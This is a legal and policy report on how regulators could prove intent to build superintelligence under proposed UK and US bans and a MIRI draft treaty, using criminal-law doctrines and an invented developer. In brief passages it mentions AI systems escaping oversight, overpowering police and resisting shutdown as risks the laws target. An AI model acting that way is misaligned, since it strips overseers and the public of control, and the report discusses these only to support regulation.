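# Proving That a Developer Intends to Build Superintelligence

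## What a ban on superintelligence is, and why a developer's aim matters

A ban on superintelligence is a law that forbids anyone to build, and usually also to operate, an AI system that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Members of the UK and US legislatures introduced bills for such a ban in September 2026, and neither has become law. Violations of either would be hard to prove. The engineers, chips and training methods that might one day produce superintelligence already produce chatbots, coding assistants and tools for drug research, so an inspector at a data centre may find nothing that marks the work as forbidden. Often the only difference between a lawful project and an unlawful one will be what the developer was trying to make, which a regulator or court would have to establish from evidence.

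### Superintelligence and ordinary AI progress

Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and definitions of it vary. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin gives this definition on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank and campaign group.

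Researchers at Google DeepMind have a scale that separates those two requirements. Lord Tarassenko described it in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It has five levels, from systems that match an unskilled person to systems that outperform every human, and it rates narrow systems separately from general ones. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold, is already at the top of the narrow scale. Campaigners for a ban do not object to programs like that, and the Future of Life Institute wants more tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

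Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies between present models and superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the terms in their usual sense, in which AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass it. People disagree about how far along the industry is. In January, Tarassenko put general AI at the lowest of the five levels. On 3 September, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

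If the steps are that close together, a ban's scope depends heavily on the drafter's choice of verb. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of the US bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which would include AGI. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Other drafters define the systems by their danger instead of comparing them with humans. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape oversight and upset international stability.

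General AI progress has no endpoint of this kind. Developers make each model somewhat better than the last, sell it and start on the next. A company could reach superintelligence this way without ever starting a superintelligence project, and a company that does aim for superintelligence could produce only a decent coding assistant.

### From an open letter to two bills

The call for a ban reached a wide public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. In the text that Hardin reproduces, its signatories asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did people who agree on little else, including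 Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Baroness Foster told the Lords in January that some 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 others had signed. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Russell read this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense", which is a fair reading of the first condition. A preamble to the Statement, which one signatory reproduced in the essay *The perpetual technological cage*, contrasts useful AI tools with the "stated goal" of many leading companies to build superintelligence in the coming decade. So from the start the campaigners identified what they opposed partly by companies' stated goals.

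The same framing has appeared in British politics. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed to make "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", where "pursuit" refers to a developer's aim. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones listed the proposals of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, and the first was to ban "deliberate" development of superintelligence.

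Lord Hunt had opened that debate by asking whether the government would seek an international moratorium. He argued that AI companies had made the race to superintelligence their explicit goal. Several peers doubted that a moratorium could work. Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Lord Markham said that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need huge, visible plants, and he thought superintelligence would be far easier to hide. He also thought a one-sided halt would favour North Korea or al-Qaeda. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that the UK regulates most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, and declined to speculate about new legislation.

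Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that private members' bills of this type very rarely become law. The government would not back the bill, but ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Its second reading, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19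 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal department has written rules for them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*.

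### Too late or too wide

The simplest ban would forbid only the finished system and allow all the work leading up to it. Nobody would need to prove the developer's aims, since experts could test the system. But the ban would apply only once the system existed, when it may be too late to enforce. Clement-Jones told the Lords that once a system surpasses human intelligence in every domain, people will have lost the ability to control it, and rules about its use will come too late. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence to cover an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Such a system might be able to stop officers from seizing it.

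A ban can also cover earlier stages, forbidding every step that might lead to superintelligence. But those steps include training larger models, buying chips and making models better at reasoning, which most of the AI industry does every week. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says frontier AI "can serve many purposes". Much of the research behind it is dual-purpose, meaning that the same work serves both lawful AI development and the building of superintelligence. A method that helps a model find errors in its own code is as useful to a model designing its successor as it is to a bank's software team. Safety work is also dual-purpose. A team that measures how well a model can deceive people has to build tests for deception, and somebody else could use those tests to train a model to deceive better.

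A ban would not have to depend on a developer's intent if legislators could draw a line that anyone can measure. Hunt pointed to the Warnock committee, which proposed the 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when embryos survived in the laboratory for only two days. The precedent is attractive because the committee settled the moral question before the technology arrived. But inspectors can enforce that limit by counting days, without asking what the embryologist intended, and AI has no comparable measure.

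The nearest equivalent in AI is a limit on computing power. According to Stan, the US bill's pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). An inspector can learn little from the size of a training run about whether it is leading towards superintelligence. A very large run may produce a better translator, while a cleverer method that uses less computing power may get closer to superintelligence. Both bills also restrict some precursors, meaning resources, capabilities or research goals that the drafters treat as steps towards superintelligence. Where a precursor has ordinary uses, an inspector can likewise learn little from it about whether a developer's work is leading there.

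A ban that depends on the developer's aim falls between these. Two engineers can run the same experiment on the same machines, one to improve an accounting product and the other to bring superintelligence nearer. A law against work done *in order to* build superintelligence would cover the second engineer's work at an early stage without covering the first's. The drawback of such a law is that nobody can observe an aim.

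### The example developer

This report tests each rule and each kind of evidence on an invented company. The company's public mission is to build "superintelligence for everyone". Its roadmap includes a milestone called the "automated researcher", an AI system that would do AI research by itself. It has completed a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the US bill's pause. It sells a profitable coding product, and it has promised to stop if it cannot show that its next systems are safe.

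Real developers have made promises like this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta as saying it would "stop development" and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" if their technology passed the point at which they could operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complains that none of the three has done much to act on its commitment.

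Each of the five facts has an innocent explanation. The mission may be marketing. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement, complained that big technology companies use "superintelligence" to mean products that imitate humans and make fortunes from advertising. The automated researcher may be a way to save on salaries. The training run may have been meant only to produce a better coding product, and the product shows that the company has a lawful business. The promise looks like ordinary caution.

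A prosecutor would argue that the same facts show an intent to build superintelligence. The company has announced what it wants to build, plans to automate the research needed to get there, and has bought the computing power. It pays for this work with the coding product. The prosecutor would add that a company with no intention of building superintelligence would hardly need to promise when it would stop.

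### Offences, standards of proof and kinds of evidence

Criminal lawyers usually divide an offence into an act, a result and a mental state. The mental state, or *mens rea*, is what the accused intended, knew or disregarded at the time. In a murder by shooting, the act is firing the gun, the result is the victim's death, and the mental state is the intent to kill or, in English law, to cause serious injury.

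Some offences need no result. Under English law a person who enters a building as a trespasser, intending to steal, is a burglar from the moment of entry, even if he leaves with nothing. A ban on pursuing superintelligence would have a similar shape. The first offence in ControlAI's draft consists of intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop such a system, and a court could convict although no such system ever existed. (The draft also reaches developers who are reckless about the risk.)

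The comparison with burglary fails in one way that affects every question of proof. A burglar's entry is already wrongful, which gives a jury good reason to suspect that he intended a further crime. But training a large model is ordinary business for an AI company, and when the act is lawful in itself, the charge depends almost entirely on the developer's mental state.

How firmly the state must prove a developer's aim depends on the proceedings. In *In re Winship* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt every fact that makes up a crime, which includes the defendant's aim where a statute makes it part of the crime. English judges now generally tell juries that they must be sure of the defendant's guilt before they convict. In most civil cases, such as a claim for damages, a fact need only be shown to be more likely than not. English lawyers call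 this test the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it the preponderance of the evidence.

Regulators can often act on less evidence than a conviction requires. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could send inspectors into a company on reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The home secretary could also suspend the company's work on a reasonable belief that it was breaking the law and that continuing would create a material risk. The evidence about the example developer might therefore be enough to justify an inspection but not to convict anyone.

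Evidence of aim can be direct or circumstantial. Direct evidence is the person's own statement of the aim, such as an email in which a chief executive writes that the next model is meant to be superintelligent. Circumstantial evidence is facts from which a court infers the aim, such as the chips a company bought, the people it hired, and the milestones it set. Courts in both countries will convict on circumstantial evidence alone. In 1866 an English judge, Chief Baron Pollock, compared such evidence to a rope, whose cords together may hold a weight that would break any one of them.

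The strength of circumstantial evidence depends on how often innocent people would produce the same evidence. Probability theory makes this exact, though courts do not calculate this way. After a new piece of evidence, the odds that the developer is pursuing superintelligence equal the previous odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the developer has that aim to its probability if the developer does not.

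Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a developer aiming to build superintelligence start out even, and that 90% of developers with that aim would carry out a 10^26 training run, compared with 80% of those who only want better products. The ratio is 1.125, so the run raises the probability of the aim only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that 90% of developers with the aim would publish a mission statement like this one, but only 30% of the others would. That ratio is 3. If the two facts are otherwise unconnected, the combined odds are 3.375 to 1, or 77%, which meets the civil standard of proof but falls well short of the criminal one. This result depends heavily on the 30% figure. If 80% of ordinary developers would adopt the same slogan because investors and recruits like it, the two facts together raise the probability to only 56%.

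## What the proposed bans would require a prosecutor to prove

A prosecutor has to prove a developer's aim only if the definition of the offence includes one. The UK and US bills each contain several prohibitions, some of which would allow a conviction without proof that the developer wanted to build superintelligence.

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the UK bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clause numbers and quotations below come from the May 2026 draft, and the version introduced in September may differ in places.

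### How the UK bill defines superintelligence and its precursors

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by a system's power to damage national security through defeating or evading the armed forces, the police or other arms of the state. Human intelligence is not part of the definition. A system that outperformed every living scientist but could not resist the police would therefore fall outside it, while a narrow hacking program might fall inside it if it could disable police communications across the country.

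This makes a developer's own words less useful to a prosecutor than they seem. The example developer promises "superintelligence for everyone", but it would tell a court that it meant a very capable assistant and never wanted a system that could defeat the army. If the offence requires an aim, the prosecutor might have to show that the company wanted a system with the powers listed in clause 3. A court might instead accept weaker proof, that the company wanted a particular system and knew it would have those powers. The draft doesn't specify which proof is required.

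The draft also covers three sorts of precursor. Clause 4 deals with resources, chiefly computing power, whose suppliers would have to keep records and report suspicions. Clause 5 lists four skills that ministers must treat as signs that a system is approaching superintelligence: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no meaningful human control over the steps that matter.

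Some of these skills have obvious commercial uses. The money-acquiring skill includes running a business that earns enough to pay for infrastructure or staff, and a company selling AI agents to online retailers would want its agents to do roughly that. High-risk technology includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and also vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm" if they present a substantial risk to public safety.

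Clause 6 covers accelerants, the draft's term for scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if achieved. Ministers would have to list automated AI research and development as an accelerant from the start. The draft defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the system shapes the agenda, designs or methods without a human having specified or approved them before each important stage.

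### "Designed to develop"

Clause 7(1) creates the main offence and gives prosecutors two routes to a conviction. The first is to prove that a person did "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system. The word "intentionally" applies to engaging in the activities, so it excludes very little, since nobody trains a large model by accident. The phrase "designed to" is harder to interpret because it could refer to what the developer wanted or to what the activity is suited to produce.

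British statutes use "designed" to refer to either a person's purpose or an object's features. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, violence can amount to terrorism if it is "designed to influence the government", which most naturally describes what the attacker wanted. The Firearms Act 1968 prohibits weapons "designed or adapted" to discharge noxious liquids, and courts applying that phrase look at the object. In *R v Formosa*, reported in 1991, the Court of Appeal held that a washing-up liquid bottle full of acid was not such a weapon, whatever its owner meant to do with it.

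Clause 7 is about activities rather than objects, which favours reading "designed to" in the first sense, as referring to the developer's aim. The second route to conviction, recklessness, also favours this reading, because the two routes would then form a familiar pair in criminal law, with one for people who want the forbidden result and one for people who recklessly risk it. On the other reading, an engineer could face life imprisonment because her ordinary research happened to be well suited to producing superintelligence. English courts are reluctant to read such a serious offence that way unless Parliament has made it clear.

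Even on the first reading, though, the aim may not have to be the defendant's own. An engineer can intentionally work on a project that her employer designed to produce superintelligence while caring only about her salary. On a literal reading she has engaged in activities "designed to" develop it. (A separate clause would give individuals a defence if they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to stay clear of an offence.)

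Under clause 7(3), a developer charged under the first route could not defend itself by showing that it intended the work to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The third exclusion matters most for dual-purpose research. If the example developer had a small team working on superintelligence inside its coding division, it would be no defence that the division's main business was coding.

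Even with the exclusion, the prosecutor must prove that somebody designed the work to develop or facilitate superintelligence. A company has no defence if it says its superintelligence work was a side project of its coding research. But most real defendants would presumably say they were doing only coding research, which denies an element of the offence, and the prosecutor would have to prove them wrong.

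Clause 7(2) makes the prosecutor's job much easier, because the prosecutor could prove a much more immediate and ordinary aim than building superintelligence. Under the clause, activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, and any activities that fall within the description of an accelerant. If a security firm sets out to build an agent that breaks into computer networks by itself, to find weaknesses before criminals do, it has designed its work to improve a precursor skill. Clause 7(2) would apply even if the firm thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

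### Recklessness and automated research

The second route in clause 7(1) covers anyone who engages in activities "with reckless disregard to the risk" of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Clause 8 requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could have that effect, and a court would presume this risk in some cases. It also requires that the person failed to give the risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. A developer who never thought about the risk could therefore be guilty, and prosecutors would not need evidence, such as an email, that anyone had acknowledged it.

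Prosecutors would need expert witnesses. AI researchers disagree about whether a given training run carries a substantial risk of producing superintelligence, and a jury would have to be sure of the answer. The word "facilitate" reduces the difficulty, because a risk of helping superintelligence along is easier to show than a risk of creating it. It also widens the offence considerably, since publishing a better training method might well facilitate superintelligence if someone else uses it.

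The excluded defences in clause 7(3) do not apply to this route, and a court would have to take into account a developer's extra precautions, except those "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" the development of superintelligence. A team filtering hacking material out of the training data would count in the example developer's favour, but a team working out how to keep a superintelligent system under control would not, although many AI safety researchers would consider the second team's work more important.

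Of the offences with severe penalties, the one in Clause 14 requires the least proof of what the defendant was trying to achieve. A person commits it by intentionally engaging in activities that fall within the description of an accelerant, which initially means automated AI research. A prosecutor would not have to show that the research was meant to lead to superintelligence, carried a substantial risk of doing so, or succeeded.

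The prosecutor would still have to prove an aim, because the draft defines an accelerant as an objective. Someone must have been trying to get AI systems to do AI research with material autonomy. But AI companies are much more likely to write down that objective than to write down an intention to build something that could overpower the police. The example developer has put an "automated researcher" on its roadmap, so the prosecutor would mainly have to show that employees were working towards it. The company's best answer would be that humans approve the plan before each important stage, which would take the work outside the definition. The evidence would then be mostly about who approved which experiments and when, and whether the approvers had read the proposals.

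Clause 14 may be unnecessary, because clause 7(2) already treats any activity that fits the description of an accelerant as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Nearly everyone guilty under clause 14 would therefore be guilty under clause 7 too. The penalties are also the same. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction.

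These maximum penalties do not vary with the offender's mental state. A developer who wanted superintelligence, one who carelessly risked it and one who only automated some research would all face up to life in prison. Under the draft, judges would consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation when sentencing. The offender's aim is not on the list, although an English judge would probably consider it anyway.

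Clause 13 creates a lesser offence of failing, without reasonable excuse, to take precautions that ministers prescribe for AI developers. A prosecutor would not have to prove any aim, and the penalty is a fine. The May draft attaches that fine to the wrong subsection of clause 13, an error that MPs could easily correct.

### The US bill

The US bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. According to Cappelletti's description on the day the bill was introduced, the first covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and the second covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second resembles the UK definition, but it requires a threat to humanity rather than to one country's security. Sanders and Casar's early summary gave the overthrow of the US government as an example of disempowerment.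 It also extended the first definition to systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by leaving a capability switched off.

Like the UK bill, the US bill covers precursors, but it defines them as features of a system rather than as objectives. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The list also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. Del Schlangen described these provisions in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine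 Reason.

A prosecutor would start with what the system can do. If the example developer's coding product greatly accelerates AI research, it has a forbidden characteristic, whatever the company's mission statement says. The prosecutor would still have to prove a mental state, but according to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that had measured how much its model sped up its own researchers would find it hard to deny that it at least knew of the risk.

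The UK bill would allow a conviction for pursuing automated research before anyone had built a system that could do it. A ban on systems that *display* a characteristic is harder to apply to a half-finished project, because the system may not display it yet. Sanders and Casar's summary proposed penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, which would cover unfinished projects. American courts ordinarily require proof that a person charged with an attempt intended to commit the full offence. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so a prosecutor could bring such a charge only if the statute provided for it. A developer's aim would then matter most in cases brought before there was a finished system to test.

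Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, though Cappelletti reported that this maximum applies only "in some cases". For companies, the sponsors proposed the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. In their summary, they compared the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Whether the US bill outlaws present systems

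Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would make today's AI illegal because of what later AI might do. He relies partly on the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. So if the sponsors are right about the technology, their bill bans models that the leading companies already run.

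He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

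I think a court could read that word more narrowly than he does.

Automating "the process" of AI research may mean taking over all of it, which present models do not do. American courts traditionally resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, but that would help the companies little here, because a model that leaves humans in charge can still "greatly accelerate" their work.

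The sponsors might not see any of this as an objection, because their case for a broad bill is that the danger has already begun. Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November, meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that do the same in turn. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a short bill on that alone should be a priority for the new Congress. Sanders told Cappelletti in an interview that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control". If that is the worry, a law cannot wait for proof that somebody wants superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill on the grounds that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

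The early summary suggests that the sponsors did not expect to prosecute everyone at once. Under it, the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which assumes that some systems with those capabilities would remain long enough for developers to fix them. But if every leading developer is in breach on the first day, officials have to choose whom to charge. They might well choose the companies that talk most openly about superintelligence. A developer's aim would then affect whether it is charged, even though prosecutors would not have to prove that aim in court.

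### A draft treaty based on computing power

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, depends much less on the developer's aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The example developer's run of 10^26 operations would be 100 times the limit, and the company could not defend it by showing that it only wanted a better coding product.

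The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes work on more efficient training methods, because they would let a developer do more with a permitted amount of computing power. The restriction depends on what the research would make possible, so it would cover a scientist who found a way to train models with much less computing power, even if she only wanted to reduce her university's electricity bill.

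Officials would still have to decide which research advances AI towards superintelligence, and in doubtful cases they would probably want to know what the researchers were trying to do. But the agreement's restriction does not depend on the researchers' aim. As a treaty, it would bind governments, which would need their own laws to punish companies and individuals. Those laws could require prosecutors to prove a mental state.

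The table compares what each text would require.

| Provision | Conduct to be proved | Mental state to be proved | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill, clause 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence, including work to improve a precursor skill or automate AI research | Intent to engage in the activities; the aim behind them may be superintelligence or only a precursor | Life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover |
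| UK bill, clause 7(1)(b) | Activities with a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence | Unreasonable disregard of the risk, or failure to consider it properly | Same |
| UK bill, clause 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligent system | Intent to deploy or operate | Same |
| UK bill, clause 13 | Failure to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse prevents guilt | Fine |
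| UK bill, clause 14 | Work on automating AI research | Intent to engage in that work | Same as clause 7 |
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | Developing or deploying a system that meets either definition | Intent or recklessness, according to Reason | 20 years in prison in some cases; for companies, dissolution |
| US bill, ban on precursors | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six characteristics | Same | Same |
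| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, or prohibited research | None in the agreement | For each government to decide |

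## Purpose, knowledge, recklessness or strict liability

Under the two bills, a developer who wanted superintelligence and one who only ran the risk of it could receive the same sentence. A legislature that wanted to treat them differently could punish only people whose purpose was to build superintelligence. A broader offence could also cover people who knew their work would produce it, or even people who recklessly disregarded the risk. Under strict liability, a developer could be punished for a forbidden act whatever their state of mind.

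The definitions usually come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1962. The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice's *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose almost word for word. Congress has never adopted the Model Penal Code, but the Supreme Court uses it as a guide when a federal statute is unclear.

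Under the Code, a person acts purposely towards a result if causing it is "his conscious object". He acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, and recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it. Negligence, the lowest grade, applies if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Proof of a higher grade also proves the lower ones, so proof that a developer's purpose was to build superintelligence would also establish recklessness. Where a statute mentions no mental state, the Code by default requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness.

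Knowledge is defined differently for facts that already exist. A person knows such a fact if he is aware that it is highly probable, unless he actually believes it to be false. Under a ban, a prosecutor would therefore find it much easier to prove that a developer knew a finished model could already do AI research by itself than that he knew a line of research would lead to superintelligence. The latter is a future result, so knowing it requires practical certainty, which is rare.

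The Code would also settle the ambiguity in the UK bill's phrase "designed to develop", because it makes "designed" a synonym for "purposely". English criminal law has no general code, so an English court would have to work out the meaning for itself.

### Purpose and mixed motives

Purpose does not depend on the odds of success. In Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a set of model answers for law students, a man who tries to kill a woman by a method he expects to fail still intends to kill her. A start-up with a hopeless plan for superintelligence would therefore have the guilty purpose, while a leading laboratory that thought it had an even chance of producing superintelligence by accident, and hoped it wouldn't, would not. This is awkward for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the laboratory is much more dangerous than the start-up.

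Having a lawful purpose as well is no defence in principle. If the example developer wants superintelligence because it expects to make a fortune from it, building superintelligence is still one of its purposes, because it is the developer's chosen means of making the money. The developer lacks the purpose only if superintelligence would be a by-product of something else it wanted.

But the company doesn't have to prove this, only leave the jury in doubt. Dual-purpose research makes doubt easy to create, because almost any experiment that brings superintelligence nearer also improves the coding product. The company can give a true commercial reason for each experiment, and a prosecutor must show that there was another reason as well. Once such a law was in force, a well-advised company would make sure every project file contained a business case.

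### Knowledge and virtual certainty

English law treats some results as intended even though the person who caused them didn't want them. In *Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers. He intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". Since killing or seriously injuring the child was not the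 father's purpose, a jury could find intention only if he had foreseen serious injury as a virtual certainty.

Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of foresight is a form of intention or only evidence of it. One commentator had been sure that it was only evidence until Lord Steyn gave his speech in the Woollin case (see the article *Woollin*). Steyn also said that "intent" need not have the same meaning in every offence, so a court applying a superintelligence ban would not be bound to follow the murder cases.

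Whichever view is right, the standard would excuse nearly every AI developer, because researchers cannot be virtually certain that an untried method will work. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 companies each have an independent 20% chance of building superintelligence within a decade. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^20, or nearly 99%. Each company could truthfully say that its own work would probably not produce superintelligence, even if everyone in the industry knew that it was coming.

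Steyn accepted that his test had a gap of this kind. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may not be guilty of murder. Steyn thought this tolerable because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. A ban limited to purpose and knowledge would need a similar lesser offence.

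American antitrust law has a looser knowledge requirement. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were quoting to customers. They said they did so to comply with a separate law on price discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the manufacturers wished to fix prices. Proof that they knew the *probable* effect of their calls was enough, even if their motive was respectable.

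A rule like this would cover the example developer's coding product, because a company that knew its work would probably lead to superintelligence could not avoid liability by blaming its customers. However, the Court limited the rule to cases in which the harmful effect had occurred. For other cases, it mentioned only purpose as a basis for conviction. Prosecutors enforcing a superintelligence ban would want to bring all their cases before the harmful effect occurred.

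### Wilful blindness

A company might try to avoid guilty knowledge by not finding things out. Courts address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which English judges developed in the nineteenth century and the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a French company's deep fryer and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It chose a model sold outside the United States, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find the French company's patent.

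The Court held that Pentalpha could be treated as knowing of the patent. To be treated this way, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Recklessness requires only that a person know of a substantial risk and carry on. The appeal court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which the Supreme Court rejected as too weak.

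Suppose the example developer suspects that its newest model can already carry out AI research by itself, which the US bill would forbid. If it gives outside testers an older model and lets them think it is the new one, it is doing to them what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. If it builds a test for automated research and then shelves it on legal advice, a jury might well find wilful blindness there too. But a company that never built the test has probably taken no deliberate action, even if it benefits from not knowing. The doctrine is also of little use against a developer whose superintelligence project is unfinished, because no test today can show whether a future method will work.

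Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute because two mental states seem equally blameworthy. He added that a person's blame for wilful blindness may depend on why they preferred not to know. An AI laboratory, for example, might decline to build a test for a dangerous skill because it feared that somebody would misuse the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) called the ruling "somewhat surprising" and noted that it might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

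### Recklessness

English law once counted people as reckless for missing a risk that would have been obvious to anyone else. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in *R v G* (2003), summarised in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the buildings and caused about £1 million of damage. Both sides accepted that the boys had not realised it might spread. The jury still convicted them, because an earlier case, *R v Caldwell*, required the judge to measure them against a reasonable adult.

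The Lords quashed the convictions. They held that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. Someone who fails to see the risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but that should not make him guilty of a serious crime.

A person who notices a risk and then refuses to think about it is still reckless. In *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (High Court of Justice, 2006), a pedestrian who had been drinking and smoking cannabis ran into the road without looking and dented a car. The magistrates found that he was aware of the risks and "deliberately closed his mind" to them. His lawyer argued that these findings were inconsistent, but the judges disagreed because a person must notice a risk before he can close his mind to it.

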